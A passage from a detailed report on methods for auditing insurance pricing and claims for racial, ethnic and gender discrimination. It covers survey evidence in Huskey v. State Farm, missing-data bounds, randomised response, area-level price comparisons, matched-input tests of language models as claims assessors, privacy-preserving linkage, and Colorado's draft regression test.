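| Had to supply extra material | 46% | 64% | 18 | 9 to 27 |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | 9 | 0 to 18 |

The result on paperwork is strong, and the other two are borderline. The complaint reports a less than 10% chance that a difference like the third would arise at random, a looser threshold than the usual 5%. It also describes the remaining 51% of white respondents as having had "one-to-three" contacts, so people with exactly three seem to belong to both categories, although the percentages add up to 100.

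These gaps are raw, and the complaint does not mention any adjustment for the size of the claim, the type of damage or the state, any of which could affect how much paperwork an insurer demands. Respondents also reported their treatment from memory, and the complaint does not give the number of people YouGov approached or the number who declined. Asking people their race avoids the error of imputing it, but the other usual sources of survey error remain.

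State Farm said the suit did "not reflect the values we hold", NPR Illinois (2022) reported. In its motion to dismiss, State Farm objected that the plaintiffs blamed an "unspecified combination" of algorithmic tools that "somehow" affected Black policyholders. It also criticized how the survey defined its response categories and said the survey may not have controlled for factors other than race.

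Judge Virginia Kendall ruled on the motion in September 2023, letting the case go ahead on one of its three grounds, a section of the Fair Housing Act that forbids discrimination in services connected with a dwelling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023). She dismissed a claim that State Farm had made homes "unavailable", because neither woman had shown that the company's delay forced her out. She also dismissed a claim under the section on housing finance, because an earlier appeal ruling had held that insurance is not financial assistance.

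The surviving claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a policy harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. Such a claim requires a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. Kendall found all three plausible, and answered criticism of the survey by saying that plaintiffs at this stage need a "plausible—rather than airtight" disparity. State Farm also invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops general federal laws from overriding state insurance regulation. Kendall saw no conflict with Illinois law so far but left the company free to raise the defence again.

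The case has moved slowly since then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reproduces a February 2024 order limiting the first phase of evidence-gathering to the tools State Farm uses to sort suspicious or complex claims from simple ones. The magistrate judge remarked that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The order left claims data for the whole proposed class to a second phase. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to compel more disclosure. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court had not decided whether to certify a class.

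No court has found that State Farm discriminated or that the survey was sound. But 799 people's answers about themselves, together with the story of the two neighbours, were enough for the case to survive a motion to dismiss without imputation or help from the insurer.

### What the silent applicants could hide

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 applications and declines 1,000 of them. It asks all the applicants for their group, and 6,000 answer.

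| | Stated group A | Stated group B | No answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,400 | 600 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Declined | 540 | 72 | 388 | 1,000 |
| Share declined | 10% | 12% | 9.7% | 10% |

Among applicants who answered, the insurer declined 12% of group B and 10% of group A. The auditor wants the decline rates for all applicants. Suppose a reliable outside source shows that group B makes up 10% of the 10,000 applicants. Group B then has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 did not answer.

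The insurer knows that it declined 388 of the silent applicants, but it doesn't know how many of them belong to group B. If none do, it declined 72 of group B's 1,000 applicants, or 7.2%. If all of them do, it declined 460, or 46%. The data are consistent with any rate between these bounds. Group A's rate falls from 10.3% to 6% as group B's rises, because the total number of declined applicants is fixed. So group B's rate could be anywhere from 3 percentage points below group A's to 40 points above it.

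This range exists because the people in group B who did not declare their group may have fared differently from those who did. Sampling error plays no part, so an insurer with ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would get the same bounds. Equal response rates do not remove the range either, since 60% of each group answered here. If the auditor did not know group B's share of applicants, the range would be wider, from 1.7% to 46.6%.

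To narrow the range of possible decline rates, the auditor has to assume something about the applicants who did not answer. The usual assumption is that, within each group, they were declined at the same rate as those who answered, which gives 12% for group B and 10% for group A. The auditor can check this only weakly. Under the assumption, the insurer would be expected to have declined about 408 of the applicants who did not answer. It declined 388, a difference that chance could easily produce, but many other combinations of rates also produce 388. A more credible version assumes equal rates only among people with similar applications, such as those of the same age and risk.

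A looser assumption is that the insurer declined members of group B who did not answer at between half and twice the 12% rate of those who did. That narrows group B's overall decline rate to between 9.6% and 16.8%, but the gap with group A could still be anything from slightly below zero to 7.6 percentage points.

An auditor might instead assume that people who expect a refusal are more likely to hide their group. Under that assumption, the members of group B who didn't declare it fared at least as badly as those who did, and the group's overall rate is at least 12%. But Baeder and colleagues cite evidence only that non-reporting is correlated with race, which doesn't show whether the people who withhold their race are worse risks. Applicants who expect to be accepted also skip optional questions when they are in a hurry.

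It may be more useful to work out what decline rate among people who did not answer would reverse the result. The insurer declined group B more often than group A if it declined more than 28 (7%) of the 400 group B members who did not answer. A reader can then judge whether a rate below 7% is believable for these people, given that the rate was 12% for those who answered.

Getting more answers is better still. If 90% of group B had answered, only 100 of its members would be missing, and the range could be no wider than 10 points. The auditor could also randomly pick 400 of the 4,000 applicants who didn't answer and follow up by phone and letter. If nearly all of them replied, the auditor could estimate how the other 3,600 fared, at a fraction of the cost of contacting everyone.

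### Randomised response

Some people might answer a question about their group if the answer could not expose them. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed using a spinner to protect respondents. With probability p it points to the statement "I belong to group B", and otherwise to "I do not belong to group B". The applicant spins it in private and says whether the statement is true, without revealing which statement it was.

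Write π for the true share of group B and λ for the share of people who say yes. A yes comes either from a member of group B who got the first statement or from someone else who got the second, so

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1).

The method works for any p except one half, where the answers contain no information. With p at 75%, if 30% of people say yes, the estimated share in group B is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.50, or 10%. Someone who says yes has only a 25% chance of belonging to group B, so the record reveals fairly little about that person.

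The price is a larger sample. With n answers, the variance of the estimate is

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²).

The first term is the ordinary sampling variance from a direct question, and the second is noise from the spinner. When π is 10% and p is 75%, the terms are 0.09/n and 0.75/n, so the auditor needs about 9.3 times as many answers to match the precision of a direct question. Raising p to 90% cuts this to 2.6 times, but it weakens the protection, because a person who says yes then has a 50% chance of being in group B.

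The spinner's noise affects an audit more than a headcount, because the auditor has to apply the estimator to the declined applicants separately. Suppose everyone in the earlier example answers by spinner, group B is known to have 1,000 members, and the insurer declined 120 of them. With p at 75%, the spinner's noise alone would put the auditor's estimate of that number between about 66 and 174 in 95% of cases. Group B's estimated decline rate would then be between about 7% and 17%, too wide a range to tell whether it is higher than group A's.

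A web form can replace the spinner. It keeps a person's true answer with a set probability and otherwise replaces it with another group chosen at random, so only the resulting label leaves the person's device. Computer scientists call such a label locally privatised, and they measure the protection by how much more likely a member of one group is to produce a given label than a member of another. With Warner's spinner at 75%, the ratio is three to one.

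*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) applies this idea to insurance. The insurer holds the ordinary rating factors and the outcomes, and a trusted third party holds the privatised attributes. The paper develops ways to correct for the noise and estimate a "discrimination-free" premium, which is built like the aware premium described earlier. The premium is intended for setting prices, but an auditor could compare it with the prices an insurer already charges. The paper leaves settings with several sensitive attributes to future research, so an auditor interested in, say, disabled Black customers would need additional methods.

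Randomised response does not help with people who still refuse to answer. It also depends on respondents following the instructions. If members of group B distrust the spinner and say no whatever it shows, the formula will underestimate their number, and the error will be undetectable from the answers.

### Distrust and misuse

The main objection to asking is that it does harm. An applicant who sees "What is your race?" on an insurance form may reasonably wonder what the company plans to do with the answer, and staff could later misuse the stored answers.

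Pennsylvania tries to meet this objection with rules, and a presentation published by the NAIC lists them. The form must state that answering is voluntary. The insurer must tell applicants why it is asking, promise to keep the data private and not to use them for eligibility, underwriting or rating, and accept applications from people who leave the question blank. It must also attest to the regulator that it follows these rules. An insurer could go further by having an outside intermediary collect the answers, so that its own staff never see them. These measures do not remove distrust by themselves, since an applicant who doubts the company may also doubt its promises.

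A second reply is that not asking protects people less than it seems to, since an insurer that wants to misuse race can already infer it. This is convincing for race but much weaker for religion, disability or sexual orientation, which have no comparable proxy. Asking about these creates a record the insurer might otherwise never have had. Asking is therefore most necessary for the same attributes where a leak or misuse would do the most new harm. UK data protection law places extra conditions on handling data of this kind.

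Asking after the policy has been issued may help more than making promises, because the customer can see that the answer did not affect the decision. According to AHIP, the five states' restrictions also no longer apply at that point. This timing works for an audit of claims or of the prices customers pay, but not for an audit of who gets accepted, because rejected applicants never become customers. The insurer could write to them afterwards, but they have little reason to help, and those who reply may be the ones who feel most wronged.

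## The case for testing without labelling any customer

Asking customers their race and inferring it both put a racial label on each customer's record. An auditor can avoid that by comparing prices between neighbourhoods, because the census already publishes the ethnic make-up of each one. The auditor can also send the insurer's system invented customers who differ in a single detail, or have an outside body hold the labels and return only averages. These methods expose less personal data. But comparing neighbourhoods and testing invented customers both measure something narrower than the gap between groups of real customers, and people often read too much into the results.

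### Comparing prices between areas

To compare areas, an auditor gets quotes for one standard customer at several addresses and compares the prices with the ethnic make-up of each area. Anyone who can request a quote can do this without the insurer's help.

Citizens Advice, a UK charity, tested car insurance prices this way in the summer of 2021. It had already found that, among 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt, people of colour reported paying £250 a year more than white people, even after it adjusted for age, gender and income. That adjustment left out claims and location, so the charity also commissioned 649 mystery shops. The shoppers asked Admiral, Direct Line and LV to cover a Vauxhall Corsa or a Ford Focus in eight postcodes, and kept the job, the claims history and most other answers the same (Kubiak, 2022, *BAME drivers pay £280 extra for car insurance*).

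The lowest average quote was £542 in largely white postcodes, £837 where about two-thirds of residents were people of colour, and £1,166 where more than 85% were. Citizens Advice used the smallest difference between its largely white postcodes and the others, £282.81, as a conservative estimate and called it an "ethnicity penalty" of at least £280 a year.

The charity also reported that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the difference. In Bristol, for example, quotes were over £280 higher in a postcode where 62% of residents were Black or South Asian than in one less than two miles away that was 87% white and had more crime. This is suggestive, but eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of four risk factors from that of ethnicity, however many quotes the shoppers collect in each. BBC Verify later collected thousands of quotes. Lunn (2024)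 reports in *Drivers pay a car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'* that they were a third higher in some of the English areas with the largest minority populations, even where accident and crime levels were similar.

The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices. It said that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if all their other rating factors match. It also pointed out that Citizens Advice had called the research exploratory and said it could not identify the cause.

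In the United States, an auditor can often work without collecting price quotes, because insurers have to file their pricing tables with state regulators. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) describes how it and another news organisation, Outlier Media, analysed these filings. A 2019 state law had banned pricing by "postal zone" but still let insurers group risks "by territory". For each territory, the reporters took the insurer's base rate, including every adjustment for location, and divided it by the rate in that insurer's median territory. A result of 2 means the address alone makes the starting price twice that of the median territory. They then ranked the territories and used census data to see who lived in the most expensive fifth.

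| Insurer | How it divides the state | Black residents in the most expensive fifth | White residents in the most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | Grid squares | 69% | 28% |
| Auto Club | Census tracts | 58% | 7% |
| Citizens | Census block groups | 57% | 7% |
| Liberty Mutual | Counties | 76% | 41% |
| State Farm | Grid squares | 62% | Under 10% |

The reporters could not match the maps of two other large insurers to census areas. For all five insurers whose maps they could match, Black residents were far more likely than white residents to live where insurance costs most. The size of the difference depends partly on how the insurer draws its map. Liberty Mutual puts Detroit in the same territory as the rest of Wayne County, so many white suburban residents share the city's high rate, and Black residents are about twice as likely as white residents to live where the company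 charges most. At Auto Club, they are about eight times as likely.

Allstate and the parent company of Citizens objected that the analysis ignored the cost of claims, and the state regulator agreed that this made it hard to evaluate the rates. The Markup left losses out deliberately because it was asking who pays more, not whether their claims cost more. It did test two of the usual explanations, theft and population density. Removing the types of cover that pay for theft and break-ins barely changed the pattern, except at Liberty Mutual, where more people of both races ended up in the expensive areas. Accounting for density did not remove the pattern either. According to The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024), about 608,000 Black people and 1 million white people lived in Auto Club's densest areas, and over 70% of the Black residents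 but around 25% of the white residents were in the most expensive parts of them. These checks do not cover repair costs, litigation or uninsured drivers, which insurers also mentioned.

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), could include claims costs in its own area audit, published in December 2025, because it can require insurers to hand over data. The audit, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, matched each of 6.1 million policies to the ethnic make-up of a census area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Average premiums and the claims insurers expected to pay both rose with the minority share of the population. The audit then held constant expected claims costs, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and some features of the policy. In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority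 ethnic backgrounds, this reduced the difference from almost £300 to £28, on an average premium of £627. The remaining difference was £22 in Brixton and £4 in Ipswich.

Citizens Advice and the FCA do not really contradict each other. Citizens Advice found a large raw gap between areas, and the FCA found that most of such a gap disappears once differences in expected cost are allowed for. The FCA's finding matters a great deal under the cost standard, but much less to someone who thinks premiums should not differ by ethnicity at all.

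The FCA's adjustment relies on expected costs from the insurers' own models. If those models overestimate losses in minority areas, holding their estimates constant hides the error. Barakov and colleagues therefore compared the estimates with the claims actually paid. The estimates were too high by roughly the same amount everywhere except in the tenth of areas with the most minority residents, where the excess was slightly larger. When the researchers left out policies with no recorded payment, actual costs instead rose faster than expected costs as the minority share grew. But 53% of the payment figures were missing or zero, and a zero could mean either a late report or a year without a claim. The comparison is mildly reassuring, but it does not establish whether the models are accurate in the areas with the most minority residents.

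The cause of the remaining £28 is also unknown. Reynolds, who wrote *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* as the FCA's interim director of insurance, suggests that motoring convictions, fixed costs or uncertainty about risk could explain it.

### Why an area pattern need not hold for people

None of these studies observed the ethnicity of individual policyholders. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of an area is also true of the people who live there, and a hypothetical example of an insurer shows how misleading it can be.

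The insurer covers two areas. Northside has 900 white and 100 minority customers, who pay £500 on average. Southside has 400 white and 600 minority customers, who pay £600 on average. An auditor who knows only these figures sees that prices are higher in the area with more minority customers. Here are three sets of individual premiums that would produce those averages.

| Within each area | Northside, white | Northside, minority | Southside, white | Southside, minority | All white | All minority |
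|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same | £500 | £500 | £600 | £600 | £531 | £586 |
| Minority customers pay more | £490 | £590 | £540 | £640 | £505 | £633 |
| Minority customers pay less | £505 | £455 | £690 | £540 | £562 | £528 |

Minority customers could be paying nearly £130 more than white customers, or £34 less. The last row is plausible because Southside's white customers might mostly be young drivers, who are expensive to insure, while its minority customers are middle-aged.

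Smaller areas help, because prices within an area can't differ between groups if only one group lives there. But in nine out of ten of the FCA's small areas, minorities make up less than 48.5% of residents, so few areas show directly what minority customers pay. Policyholders may also differ from their neighbours. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues report in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity* that matching policies to areas implies that 12.4% of policyholders are from minority backgrounds, compared with 18.3% of the population. Even the 12.4% figure assumes that the people who buy car insurance in each area have the same ethnic mix as everyone who lives there.

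Using a standard customer removes part of the problem. If the insurer ignores ethnicity, identical customers in one postcode pay the same price, and an auditor can calculate how much of a gap between groups location alone would create. Citizens Advice estimated that 26% of people of colour in England, but 2% of white people, live in areas like the expensive ones it had tested. If everyone there paid £283 extra and nobody else did, the extra cost would average about £74 across all people of colour and £6 across all white people. The gap of £68 is about a quarter of the headline figure, though it would be larger if insurers charge more than the minimum extra in some areas, as the quotes suggest. White people make up 31% of residents in the expensive areas and pay the same extra.

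Even the £68 reflects only location. Real customers also differ in age, car and mileage, and those differences can widen the gap or narrow it. A spokesperson for Citizens' parent company said that The Markup's figures for Michigan exaggerated the real differences in price because urban customers drive fewer miles.

Comparing areas can show whether a live pricing system charges more where a minority lives and, with claims data, whether the insurer's expected costs differ in the same way. It cannot measure what each group pays on average or show that ethnicity causes the difference. Phillips and Webber (2016), in *Ethnic Penalties in Motor Insurance Premiums*, went too far when they concluded from British postcode data that the penalty "is driven by ethnicity rather than other factors".

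### Changing one detail on the file

A matched-input test directly checks whether a name or a stated attribute affects a decision. The auditor submits two files that are identical except for that detail, so any consistent difference in the result must come from it. Citizens Advice included such a test in its mystery shopping, using six names, among them Kwame Owusu, Rajesh Singh and David Taylor. The names made no statistically significant difference to the quotes, which fits the insurers' account of how they set prices.

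This result is unsurprising because a conventional pricing formula has no input for a customer's name. But a large language model that processes a whole claim file receives the name, whether or not anyone intends it to affect the decision. *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2026 study by Huang, Shamim and colleagues hosted by the consultancy Charles River Associates, tested six such models as claims assessors. It started with 1,388 vehicle claims from a public dataset, each with a photograph of the damage and some facts about the vehicle and its cover. For each claim, the models rated the damage, decided whether the claim was eligible and set a payment.

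Each model assessed every claim in 16 versions, for a total of 133,248 evaluations. The gender field read "Male", "Female", "Non-binary" or "Not Specified". Each of these entries appeared with and without a matching name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), and with and without a short description of the accident, which a language model had written in a separate run without any clue to gender. For every model and outcome, the researchers compared each pair of gender entries within each combination of name and description, making 432 comparisons. Nine differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

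| Model | File also contained | Favoured entry | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Name and description | Not Specified | Female | $157 |
| GPT-4o | Name and description | Not Specified | Non-binary | $142 |
| GPT-4o | Name | Not Specified | Male | $147 |
| GPT-4o | Name | Not Specified | Female | $288 |
| GPT-4o | Name | Not Specified | Non-binary | $242 |
| GPT-4o | Name | Male | Female | $128 |
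| GPT-4o | Description | Non-binary | Male | $236 |
| GPT-5 | Name | Not Specified | Male | $136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Description | Non-binary | Not Specified | 1.7 points more often eligible |

Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant differences. An auditor who had compared only men with women, using complete files, would have passed all six models. Huang and colleagues conclude that an audit should cover every value the gender field can take and every kind of file the system will receive in practice.

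The evidence of unequal treatment is strong for GPT-4o but weak for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each have a single finding. The researchers corrected for multiple testing separately within 18 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of model and outcome, at a 5% threshold. About one of those sets could be expected to produce a false positive even if no model treated anyone differently.

It is also unclear which details in the files affected GPT-4o's output. Every named claimant of unspecified gender was called Taylor, and this group's advantage vanished when the researchers removed the names, so the name itself may have caused it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing more names. Names cannot explain the $236 difference in the files without them, so the gender field had some effect of its own.

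The researchers wrote the instructions, so the study tested six models in a plausible role, not any insurer's claims department. A real system would add company rules, other software and usually some human review. The insurer, or a regulator with access, could run the same test on a copy of the live system. Either would have to repeat it after each update, since GPT-4o produced seven of the differences and its successor only one.

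A more basic limitation is that the test measures only the effect of the detail the auditor changes. The invented auto insurer from the start of this report priced only on mileage and credit, so switching customers from group A to group B does not change any of the 2,000 premiums. Group B still pays $80 more on average. Holding credit and address fixed in a matched pair isolates the effect of the changed detail, but it also prevents the test from detecting discrimination that works through credit or address.

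An auditor could change the address too. An insurance agent did this for The Markup with quotes for three Black women in Detroit. One quote dropped from around $3,500 a year to just under $1,800 when the agent changed the address to one in a mostly white suburb 13 miles away. But this test shows the effect of the address, so it has all the difficulties of an area comparison. If the auditor changes credit, occupation and address together to make a "typical" Black customer, someone has to decide what is typical. That requires data on real customers, which the test was meant to avoid needing.

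Passing a matched-input test therefore shows, at most, that a system does not react noticeably to the name or field in the files tested. Failing one is much more informative, because both files describe the same risk, so the insurer cannot use risk to explain the different results.

### Letting someone else hold the labels

Linkage comes closest to the comparison an auditor would make if the insurer knew everyone's group. The insurer sends an intermediary a coded identifier and an outcome, either a premium or a decision, for each customer. Another organisation, which holds people's protected attributes, sends the same identifiers with each person's group. The intermediary matches the records, calculates the average outcome for each group and returns only the averages, so customers are labelled but the insurer never sees the labels.

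The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation considered both intermediaries of this kind and inferring demographics from other data in its 2023 report *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*. An intermediary can specialise in security and handling consent, but it also accumulates sensitive records, and both sides have to trust it.

Secure computation can reduce the need for that trust. It is a family of cryptographic methods that let organisations calculate results from their combined data without showing each other the data. One method uses encryption that lets anyone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by ordinary numbers, without being able to read them. Suppose three customers pay £400, £500 and £700, and the first and third belong to group B.

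1. The organisation that knows the groups writes 1 for each member of group B and 0 for everyone else. It encrypts the list (1, 0, 1) so that even two 1s look different, and sends it to the insurer.
2. The insurer multiplies each encrypted entry by that customer's premium and adds up the results. It now has an encrypted total that it cannot read.
3. The insurer also adds up the encrypted entries themselves, which gives an encrypted count of group B, and sends both numbers back.
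4. The other organisation decrypts them, gets £1,100 and 2, and reports an average premium of £550 for group B.

The insurer never learns who is in group B, and the other organisation never sees an individual premium. To calculate an adjusted gap, they repeat the calculation within each mileage band, or within groups defined by any other factor the auditor allows. Each further breakdown reveals a little more, and a total for a group of one person is that person's premium, so the parties need rules about small groups. They also have to match their customer lists first without disclosing them, which requires a separate method.

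Encryption does not stop an insurer from submitting altered premiums, and the calculation would still average them correctly. An auditor has to confirm that the data came from the deployed system before drawing conclusions about it.

The best-known working example is Project Lighthouse, the Airbnb system described earlier, which relies on careful anonymisation rather than the encrypted arithmetic above. According to Appel and colleagues, the company started the project in 2020 with Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation, after an experiment showed that hosts rejected guests at different rates when researchers changed the guest's name. The outside firm that judged guests' race saw their first names and photographs.

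Even with names removed, an Airbnb employee could have identified some guests from the results. If only one guest had exactly 41 accepted requests and 7 rejected ones, the employee could look up those numbers and find the account. Airbnb therefore adjusted the counts so that at least a minimum number of guests shared each combination, a property called k-anonymity. Guests with 2, 3 and 5 acceptances, for example, might all appear with the average, 3.33. Airbnb also required each set of matching guests to include more than one perceived race, because otherwise anyone who could place a guest in a set would know that guest's perceived race. Averaging across guests of different races can make a real gap look smaller, so Airbnb ran simulations beforehand. They indicated that it could still detect disparities of the size it cared about.

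Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) describes its main measure, the booking success rate, as the share of reservation requests that end in a confirmed booking. The Spokesman-Review reported that in a random sample of 750,000 requests from 2021, the rate was 94.1% for guests perceived to be white and 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black. This means that 5.9% of requests from the first group failed, compared with 8.6% from the second, a failure rate nearly 1.5 times as high. Airbnb measured this gap among real users on its live platform, which neither an area comparison nor a test with invented files can do.

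Project Lighthouse has limits that would matter more to an insurer. A pricing formula does not use customers' appearance, and insurers seldom have photographs of them. The insurer would need a partner that already holds self-declared data on the same people, as the Social Security Administration did for the Federal Trade Commission. If the partner knows the group of only 60% of customers, the missing data on the other 40% can hide as large a disparity as the missing answers did in the earlier example. If the partner fills the gaps by inferring race from names and addresses, it reintroduces errors of inference that the insurer cannot inspect.

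The company that commissions the work also chooses which outcomes to link. People who worked on the first wave of Project Lighthouse told Tech Brew (2021) that it was devoted to whether hosts accepted guests. It probably did not cover the effects of Smart Pricing, the algorithm that suggests prices to hosts.

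## The dispute among US regulators and insurers over testing by race

US states regulate insurance, so their insurance departments largely decide whether insurers must compare outcomes by race. Colorado drafted a single test for every life insurer that uses external consumer data. New York expects insurers to assess their own models and lets them choose the method. The NAIC has written a questionnaire that includes questions about testing but does not require a comparison by race. Insurers object to each approach, and some of their objections have merit.

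### The insurers' case

The first argument against testing outcomes by race rests on the cost standard. A comparison of average premiums ignores losses, so an insurer can fail it while pricing every policy correctly. If the insurer then lowers one group's premiums to close the gap, customers with the same expected losses pay different prices, which the cost standard forbids.

The law does not usually require equal averages across racial groups. Even Colorado's statute accepts cost as a defence, so an insurer can fairly object to a test that fails it for gaps the statute allows.

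An insurer that estimates its customers' race creates a sensitive record without asking them, and the results of its testing could help someone sue it. The plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm* had to rely on a survey because they could not see the company's files. An internal table of claim delays by race would have been much stronger evidence.

Trade associations expressed the worry about disclosure most plainly in their comments on the NAIC's questionnaire. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told regulators in December 2025 that confidentiality was among his members' most important issues, according to minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He thought the law generally protected what insurers disclose in an examination, but often not in a rate filing. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members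 hold 93% of the industry's assets, also wanted protection from penalties based on the findings. Its *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025) said that companies that took part in a trial of the questionnaire "should not be subject to any punitive compliance measures".

A regulator could review a model's inputs instead of testing its outcomes. It could ban inputs that have no sensible connection to risk and demand evidence of cost for the rest, and nobody would need to know or guess a customer's race. This is the most attractive part of the case, but the ACLI's own letter makes it harder to accept. The last of the questionnaire's four exhibits lists the kinds of data a model uses. Gyger and colleagues asked the NAIC to delete that exhibit as "an overly burdensome manual process" and suggested that its privacy working group take up the subject. They also wanted to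 exclude algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. The regulators refused because a system that only advises a person still influences the decision.

Input reviews also have a limit that even full cooperation would not remove. In the earlier example of the invented auto insurer, the insurer's files look the same whether credit predicts accidents or merely stands in for group membership. In both cases, a reviewer would see that customers with poor credit cost $100 more a year and would approve the surcharge.

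The argument from cost is therefore a good reason not to treat every gap as a violation, but it is a weak objection to measuring gaps. An insurer that says its gap reflects losses is claiming that losses differ between groups, and it needs group data to support that claim.

### Colorado's draft test

Colorado's statute against unfair discrimination through external consumer data, SB21-169, dates from June 2021. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues call it the first of its kind (*NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, 2024). The legislature left the details to the state's Division of Insurance, which released a draft test for life insurers on September 28, 2023 (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025).

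The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require a life insurer to estimate the race of everyone who had applied since it began using external consumer data. The insurer would have to use BIFSG, which combines surname, first name and address, and sort applicants into four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian and Pacific Islander, and white. It would then run two regressions, one on its decisions to offer cover and one on its prices.

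| | Offer of cover | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of cover |
| Type of regression | Logistic | Linear |
| Allowed factors | Policy type, amount of cover, age, gender, tobacco use | The same |
| First threshold | Difference from white applicants with p below 0.05 | Difference from white policyholders with p below 0.05 |
| Second threshold | Five percentage points or more | At least 5% above the average for all policies |

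The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. An insurer whose p-values were all 0.05 or higher could stop there, even if it had too few applicants for the regression to detect a serious gap. An insurer with a significant difference would go on to the second threshold, and would have to search for the variables responsible only if the same group crossed both.

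The second thresholds can miss large relative differences. Suppose an insurer denies 3% of white applicants and 7.9% of otherwise similar Black applicants. Black applicants are more than two and a half times as likely to be denied, but the difference is only 4.9 percentage points, so the insurer doesn't have to do anything more.

The 5% price threshold applies to the difference between a group's average price and the average for all policyholders, including the group's own members. If white policyholders pay $10.00 per $1,000 and Black policyholders, who hold a fifth of the policies, pay $10.60, the overall average is $10.12. Black policyholders then pay 6% more than white policyholders but only 4.7% more than the overall average, so the test ends. The draft also does not specify whether insurers should adjust this comparison for age, which affects life insurance prices by far more than 5%.

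The draft also left much of the method for inferring race unspecified. It entered race into the regressions as dummy variables, which are normally 0 or 1. This suggests one label per person, but the draft did not explain how to turn BIFSG's probabilities into labels. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned that an insurer's result could change depending on which census year it used and whether it used labels or probabilities.

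### Any change in a coefficient

The last step drew the actuaries' sharpest objection. An insurer that crossed both thresholds would run two further regressions on the same outcome. The first would include every variable the insurer used, from external consumer data to traditional factors such as medical history. The second would add each person's estimated race. The insurer would then check whether the coefficient of each external variable, the amount the variable adds to the prediction, differed between the two regressions. If it did, the variable would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer would have to start fixing the problem immediately.

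It is reasonable to suspect that credit was standing in for race if credit matters less once race is in the model. But the draft set no minimum size for the change. The American Academy of Actuaries noted that "adding variables will change the coefficients", because a regression estimates all of them together.

For a linear regression, the relationship is exact. Write b for a variable's coefficient without race in the model and b′ for its coefficient with race added. With one racial group and one reference group,

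b = b′ + c × d,

where c is the difference that group membership makes to the outcome when everything else is equal, and d is the change in the share of people in the group when the variable goes up by one, with the other variables held constant. The coefficient stays the same only if c or d is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data. Suppose Black policyholders pay 10 cents more per $1,000 than otherwise identical white ones, and people with poor credit are 2 percentage points more likely to be Black. The credit coefficient then moves by a fifth of a cent. Under the draft, that would be enough to condemn the use of credit.

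The Academy said it had no threshold to recommend but offered to help find one. A more serious fault is that the draft's regressions predict the insurer's decisions, while detecting a proxy requires a comparison with claims costs. A threshold would not fix this, and the Academy did not mention it in its letter.

The invented auto insurer shows why, because a regression of its premiums on mileage and credit returns its price formula exactly, and adding group membership changes nothing. Credit therefore passes the test, even in the version of the example where credit is unrelated to accidents. If the auditor instead runs the two regressions on the claims costs of low-mileage customers, the credit coefficient falls from $100 to zero when group membership is added, so this version of the test finds the proxy. It would be hard to apply to life insurance, however, because an insurer may wait decades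 to learn whether its mortality estimates were right.

Actual life insurance prices seldom follow a formula this simple. They rise faster at older ages, and insurers often multiply factors instead of adding them. A linear regression fits such prices badly, so the race variables absorb part of the error and the other coefficients shift. The draft test might therefore pass a simple formula that contains a pure proxy and fail a complicated formula that contains none.

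Logistic regression, which the draft required for approvals, creates another problem. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In a hypothetical example, an insurer buys data on whether applicants have recently moved house. Its applicants are split evenly between two groups, and recent movers are equally common in both.

| | Denied, not moved | Denied, recently moved | Ratio of the odds |
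|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Group B | 50% | 75% | 3.0 |
| Both groups together | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |

Moving house triples the odds of denial within each group, but the odds ratio is only 2.3 when the groups are combined. The logistic coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so it rises from 0.85 to 1.10 when the insurer adds group to the model. People in each group are equally likely to have moved, and something else causes the large difference in denials between the groups. The draft would still have classed the data on house moves as unfairly discriminatory.

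The draft also did not let an insurer defend a variable at this stage by showing that it predicts deaths. The insurers' complaint about the legal standard is right on this point.

### The life insurers' counter-draft

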